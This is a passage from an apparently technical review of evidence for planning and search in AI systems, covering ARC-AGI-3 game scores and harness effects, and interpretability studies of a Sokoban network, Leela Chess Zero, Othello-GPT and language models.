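Altered chess would come closer to testing search if the task is to choose good moves, not merely legal ones. Suppose knights and bishops exchange starting squares. Memorised openings no longer apply, but the pieces still move as before and a queen is still worth more than a rook. Even a player that searches would probably get weaker, because it learned which moves to consider from ordinary chess. Extra thinking time should help it recover some of the lost strength, but should help much less if a player only has stored responses.

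New video games also make it harder for a model to rely on memorised responses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training cutoff. But this is only one run, and much of what works in the original Slay the Spire may also work in the sequel. A collection of games with hidden rules provides more systematic evidence.

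### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests abstract reasoning in AI systems. Each game has several levels. The model receives a text version of the screen and the number of the level, with no statement of the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test:

- exploration, or acting to obtain information
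- modelling, or turning observations into rules that predict what will happen
- goal-setting, or working out which future states are worth reaching
- planning and execution, or finding a way there and correcting course

Only the last of these resembles Blocksworld planning problems, where the prompt gives the rules and the goal. A model could search very well and still fail ARC-AGI-3 because it never worked out what a button does.

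The score measures how efficiently a player uses actions. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a player that takes $a$ actions on a level where the human baseline is $h$ scores

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

and later levels count for more. Someone who needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and someone who needs 100 gets 1%. This penalises players that search by trying things out in the game itself. It does not penalise search in a reasoning trace, because thinking uses no actions.

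Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

At the launch in March 2026, The Decoder reported scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less for every other frontier model. ARC Prize revised its paper the next month and put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives scores under the standard test conditions and, where available, under conditions that let a model use its provider's tools for managing long conversations.

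| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard conditions | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

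The scores for Sol and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The December scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's annual results.

With its provider's context management and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so its success did not depend on trying moves until something worked. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend to be about as efficient as humans once they understand how a game works. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

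This suggests that the hard part is usually learning the rules. If planning were the main obstacle, we would expect models to still take wasteful routes or get stuck after working out the rules. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model can learn how an unfamiliar game works, but weaker evidence that it can choose well among many alternatives.

Astra's notes show that it represented rules and multi-step plans in a form it had invented for the game it was playing. In a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the coordinates of controls or the player's position and direction. The published examples record the plans Astra settled on but not any it rejected, so they cannot show whether it compared several plans.

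### What the harness supplies

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes observations to the model and actions to the game, and it controls how much of the past the model can see. The same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, summarising a conversation when it grows too long.

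OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded all private reasoning after each action, so Sol had only its past moves and some brief notes and had to work out the game again each turn. It also lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

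Sol wrote less before each action when it could remember its earlier conclusions, so a large part of its text under the official harness must have gone into reinterpreting the game rather than comparing moves.

The harness also complicates earlier diagnoses of what models lacked. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes errors that ARC Prize found in 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. OpenAI followed up on that analysis and attributed much of its own model's confusion to lost memory. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but Astra's results support it.

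| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Effort hardly matters in the adapter but makes a large difference in the standard harness, although Astra does better there with no effort than with low effort.

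The adapter raised Astra's score by 61.5 points even with effort set to none, when Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve. So most of the gain probably came from a better record of the game, though this is an inference because ARC Prize cannot see what the preserved state contains.

Astra's near-perfect score without reasoning effort suggests that the games don't require it to examine many alternatives in a long trace, since removing the effort lowered its score by no more than two or three points. Perhaps few levels need much search once a player knows the rules. Astra might instead search within its forward passes, or have such good heuristics that it rarely needs to search. The scores do not distinguish these possibilities.

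The adapter contains no strategy for the games, so the additional success must depend on what the model can do with its own history. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a provider's customers. Astra's ability to learn rules and plan is in its weights, but it needs somewhere to store its conclusions in order to use that ability over hundreds of actions.

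Results differ when a harness has built-in strategies. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game people had designed the harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the ability in that test came from the harness's designers, and it did not transfer to the unfamiliar game.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, and checked the predictions against what happened. Its tools for the games included search algorithms. Astra supplied the description of the game and the method, and ordinary code examined the alternatives. The combined system therefore searched, but the result shows only that Astra can set up a search for an unfamiliar problem.

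The December results suggest that models can partly compensate for poor memory. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under the standard harness, well above GPT-6.2 Astra, even though GPT-6.2 Astra solved everything with its provider's adapter. Rankings under the standard harness may therefore reflect skill at keeping notes as well as at learning and planning. The adapter scores are now too close to 100% to separate the best models.

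### How unfamiliar the games are

ARC Prize keeps some of its games out of public view so that a model cannot memorise their solutions. Performance on public games can be a poor guide to performance on the hidden ones. ARC Prize noted that one winning entrant in a 2026 competition round found that tests on public games did not reliably predict its leaderboard position.

Hidden games can still resemble games that a model has practised. Opus 5 was the first leading model whose developers could have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 during training. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles and rewarded it for exploring and discovering rules, though Anthropic has not explained the gain. Such training could teach a general skill or a set of common game mechanics.

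A private set of puzzle games called Witness, made by Guanghan Ning, gives some evidence for the narrower explanation. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It cannot have learned them by experiment, so it must have recognised the kind of game or guessed well. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

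Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, but notes that the test can't show what data Anthropic used. A comparison on one unusual game is also weak evidence. Still, if Opus 5 had learned a general process for learning rules and searching, it should have outperformed its predecessor on the unfamiliar combination too, unless something specific to that game prevented it.

Astra's much higher scores make it less plausible that Astra relies on a large collection of separate game policies, because those policies would have to cover nearly every hidden game. Knowledge of a smaller set of common mechanics, and good habits of experimenting and recording results, could cover them more easily. Those habits are transferable procedures in the sense used here, and they might be enough for games where the next step is clear once the rules are known.

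Experimenters could separate the abilities by running the same games in several versions. In one, they would give the model the rules and the goal at the start, so it would not need to explore or infer the rules. If its score hardly changed, those abilities were not limiting its score. In another, they would add dead ends that look promising for several moves, while keeping the shortest solution the same length. They could then use the model's score and thinking time to measure how well it handles having to search more.

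A third version would add the revaluation test to the game. After the model has solved several levels with one control, the game would announce that the control now does something else. The next level would offer two routes, and the change would affect only the later part of one. The change should reverse the best first move in half of the trials and leave it the same in the other half. If a model gets both kinds of trial right from its first move, in games with many different mechanics, it must be using the new rule to predict where its actions lead.

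## Networks whose internal planning has been examined

Researchers have tested the behaviour of a few networks and also looked for plans inside them, so they can check how well the behaviour predicted the mechanism. Most of these networks play games, because a board gives researchers an idea of where in the network to look.

### Signs of planning without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without giving them its rules or a planning algorithm. The networks learned only from rewards, such as 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour and proposed that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think.

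The best network in "An Investigation of Model-Free Planning", the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of neighbouring squares, and the network runs its three layers three times before every move.

The DRC showed all three signs. It solved 99% of new levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% when there were seven. After training on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. Making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

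A good heuristic could also produce the first two signs. The Blocksworld network from the first section, for example, generalised very well without searching. Benefiting from extra time is harder to explain with a simple reflex, but a fixed procedure that takes many steps would benefit too. Guez and colleagues deliberately left the mechanism open, and asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. They concluded that their network had learned an approximate planning algorithm "tailored to the domain".

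### Plans inside the Sokoban network

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC to find out what it does with extra time. They used probes, which are simple models used to extract particular information from a network's activations. One probe predicted which way a box would next move from each square, and it predicted at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps in advance.

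The plan that the probe read became longer and more accurate as the network had more time. Six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the network could solve only with these extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The network had also learned to take extra steps that gave it more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these walks than at comparable moments in other levels, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

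A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers also need to change the plan and check whether the behaviour changes too. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test on levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations so that the network represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as where it would go next.

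The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size produced the long route in about 30% of cases. Edits intended to change a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. The internal plan therefore helps determine what the network does.

Bush and colleagues also tracked the network through training. It began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once its internal plans were well formed, so in this network that benefit was a good indicator of internal planning.

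It was less clear whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues showed cases in which the network first plans a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer route that works. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and the thinking time a level needed did not match the number of positions the A* search algorithm would examine.

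### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. They found that certain channels, each a grid of activations covering the board, stand for pushing a box in a given direction. High activation on a square in a "right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from there. The plan forms as follows:

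1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets start short paths, running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
2. Small sets of weights, the plan extension kernels, lengthen each path one square at a time. They favour going straight over turning.
3. A wall produces negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the path, which weakens the path and lets an alternative grow.
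4. Where two directions compete for a square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

In one level, a path growing backwards from a target reached a junction, went straight, turned and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the junction until the other branch took over and joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept its bad plan and tried to connect the paths through the wall.

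This meets the definition of search used here, although it doesn't look much like A*. The network considers partial paths, its weights encode where each push would take a box, and it keeps only the paths that avoid obstacles and link a box to a target. It can do this without scoring each complete plan separately, which may be why the earlier study found no such score.

The network's method of choosing between paths is crude. It usually picks short paths because they connect first, and it does not seem to represent their length. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two unfinished paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path because its activation was stronger when it reached the target.

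*Path Channels* describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself optimizes for something. Training penalised every step, but the network internally favours a strong path that connects early. Its internal criterion therefore differs from its reward, although the difference is harmless in Sokoban.

The account is incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels they examined, and they do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. However, four other networks they trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

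### A plan that fades with distance

The DRC was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its final stage accepts only that size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with simple probes, which let the rest of the network run on larger boards. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. On zig-zag levels, which are long but straightforward, it solved every board up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, no matter how much time it had.

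The level with the dead end, described above, shows why. The network solved it at 20 × 20 but not at 40 × 40, where the plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training had only required the kernels to carry a plan across a small board.

Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2 fixed the failure. The plan then extended far enough to solve the 40 × 40 level, and the network could also solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25. The main text of *Path Channels* gives a factor of 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 worked and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

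A simplified calculation shows why the factor matters so much. Suppose that a path keeps a share $r$ of its activation with each square it grows, so that after $k$ squares the activation is

$$a_k = r^k a_0.$$

If $r$ is 0.8, only about 4% of the activation remains after 15 squares. Multiplying $r$ by 1.2 gives 0.96, and 54% remains. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, and the activation grows with distance, so bad paths become hard to remove. The value 0.8 is made up, and the real network limits how large its activations can get. But the same trade-off between fading and instability appears in the experiments.

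The network had a planning mechanism that extended to much larger boards after a change in the strength of some weights. Someone who saw only its behaviour might have concluded that it relied on patterns from small boards and could not plan.

The mechanism is nevertheless specific to Sokoban. It can in principle handle new walls and targets, because they are part of the input, and Bush and colleagues show the network revising its plans when walls appear or disappear. But the effect of a push is built into the kernels. If a new rule let the agent pull boxes, the network's input could not convey that rule, so someone would have to change its weights. The network also could not take a description of the blocks puzzle as input.

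Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. This shows that the same design can learn to plan in another game, but not that one learned process can plan in both. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network chooses a move in a single forward pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

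"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a weaker version could not, since look-ahead was likely in those positions. It counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a solution is the solver's next turn. The experiments replaced the network's activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. If the replacement changes Leela's choice, that square held information the network needed.

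They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives to the right first move. Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which obviously matter.

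Leela also has attention heads, which move information between squares. One of them often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Cutting that single link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such links. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

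This is strong evidence that Leela uses a future move to choose its present one, but it is weaker for chess positions in general because the selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, which search would require.

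Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. Considering several sequences makes search more plausible, but one would also need to show that their predicted results determine which one Leela picks, as the competition between paths does in Sokoban.

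Look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the Leela experiments on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It argues that the network's learned priors, its general preferences about moves, override look-ahead. A wrong move is therefore limited evidence that a network failed to look ahead.

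*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested another transformer, which had learned chess purely by imitation, on unusual positions and variants. The transformer followed the rules even in positions very unlike those in its training. It only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces, and Horde, which gives one side a mass of pawns, and it played both variants worse than engines that search.

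Against players on Lichess, the transformer was nearly as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. This comparison favours the transformer, because human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings when the starting pieces are rearranged. The gap between its Chess960 and ordinary chess results was larger against engines that calculate from the rules. Those engines lose less from the rearrangement, so a larger gap would be expected if the transformer relied partly on patterns from ordinary chess. These results concern only behaviour, and come from a different network from Leela, so they cannot show whether Leela's look-ahead would still work in Chess960.

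### Following rules with local heuristics

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. Researchers could still read the state of the board from its activations almost perfectly, with each disc represented as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This suggests but does not establish that the network learned the general rule of the game, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own.

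*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the network's internals, instead found that the network appears to work out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, if someone has just played on one particular square and the two squares beside it are occupied, a rule might mark those two discs as now belonging to that player. The evidence does not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm, but the report's best guess is that there are only heuristics.

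Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves, not to win. Its training did not require it to compare moves by their results, so it is not a failed attempt at planning. The case is relevant to search because predicting results is one part of search, and Othello-GPT does something similar without a general rule. A test that only checks whether a model tracks the state correctly could not distinguish it from a model that uses a general rule.

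One commenter thought that a bag of heuristics might be close to the best method available to a transformer such as Othello-GPT. A transformer can't easily apply one rule at every position on the board, whereas the DRC does so automatically because it uses the same kernels on every square. The DRC's kernels are also simple local rules, but they amount to search because the network applies them repeatedly to competing paths and drops the paths that fail. Othello-GPT's local rules only combine to describe the board.

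### How far the evidence reaches in language models

Researchers know much less about planning inside language models. Besides the studies of hidden planning above, *Path Channels* mentions similar findings on poetry and simple block stacking. It adds that the mechanisms described in language models so far are simpler than the one in the Sokoban network, and that explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the prompts studied.

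Some of this evidence shows only what a probe can decode from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues note that one study partly decoded future words from a language model's activations but did not focus on whether those representations affected the next word. The studies that did test for an effect found something like Leela's look-ahead, usually over a short distance.

The closest evidence of search comes from the model described earlier that reasons without writing its reasoning out and sometimes switches answers. It may switch because it compared two options by their outcomes, or because its first guess lost support as the calculation went on. None of these studies traces the whole process in a language model, from proposing several actions to predicting their outcomes and choosing between them.

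Language models are also harder to study. In the Sokoban network and Leela, each square of the board has its own place in the activations, so researchers could guess where a future move would appear. In a language model, a plan for delivering packages would have no such obvious place. The language models in these studies are also smaller or older than those that did best on renamed planning problems and unfamiliar games. The lack of evidence for internal search in language models is therefore only weak evidence against it.

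### How well behaviour predicted the mechanism

| Network | Behavioural sign | Mechanism found | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC in Sokoban | Solves new levels and benefits from thinking time | Partial paths that grow, compete and fade at obstacles | New layouts and, after repair, larger boards; the effect of a push is fixed in the weights |
| Leela in chess | Solves hard puzzles in one forward pass | Future moves that influence the first move; several lines considered, but no test of how it chooses between them | Chess, with large differences between positions |
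| Chess transformer trained by imitation | Plays legal moves in strange positions and partly adapts to variants | No test for internal look-ahead | Chess and, to some extent, its variants |
| Othello-GPT | Predicts legal moves | Many local rules that reconstruct the board | Othello; the task needs no planning |
| Language models | Sometimes write towards a later word | Later words represented in advance, with an effect on earlier ones | Several kinds of text, but inconsistent and mostly short-range |

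Improving with extra thinking time was the most informative of Guez and colleagues' three signs of planning, but a network can plan without showing it. A network without memory repeats the same calculation when it sees the same position again, so extra time cannot help it. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in such a network, a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and Leela also looks ahead within a single forward pass. To test networks like these, a tester would have to vary the number of layers instead of the thinking time.

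Generalisation was less informative about the mechanism. The DRC, which searches, and the Blocksworld network, which does not, both solved problems larger than those they had trained on. Failure to generalise was also misleading as evidence against search, since the DRC failed on long zig-zag levels only because its signal faded.

None of the behavioural signs would have shown that the DRC's search was specific to Sokoban. If a single network learned both Sokoban and the blocks puzzle and showed all three signs in each, it might have one search process or two separate ones, and transfer between the games would not show which.

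Researchers could test whether the network uses the same search process in both games by disabling the parts that extend and reject plans in Sokoban, then giving it the blocks puzzle. They would need to check that the network could still predict the result of a single action, and that disabling other parts of the same size did less damage. If it passed these checks but could no longer plan in either game, it probably uses the same search process for both. Restoring the disabled parts with activations from a successful run should then restore planning in both games.
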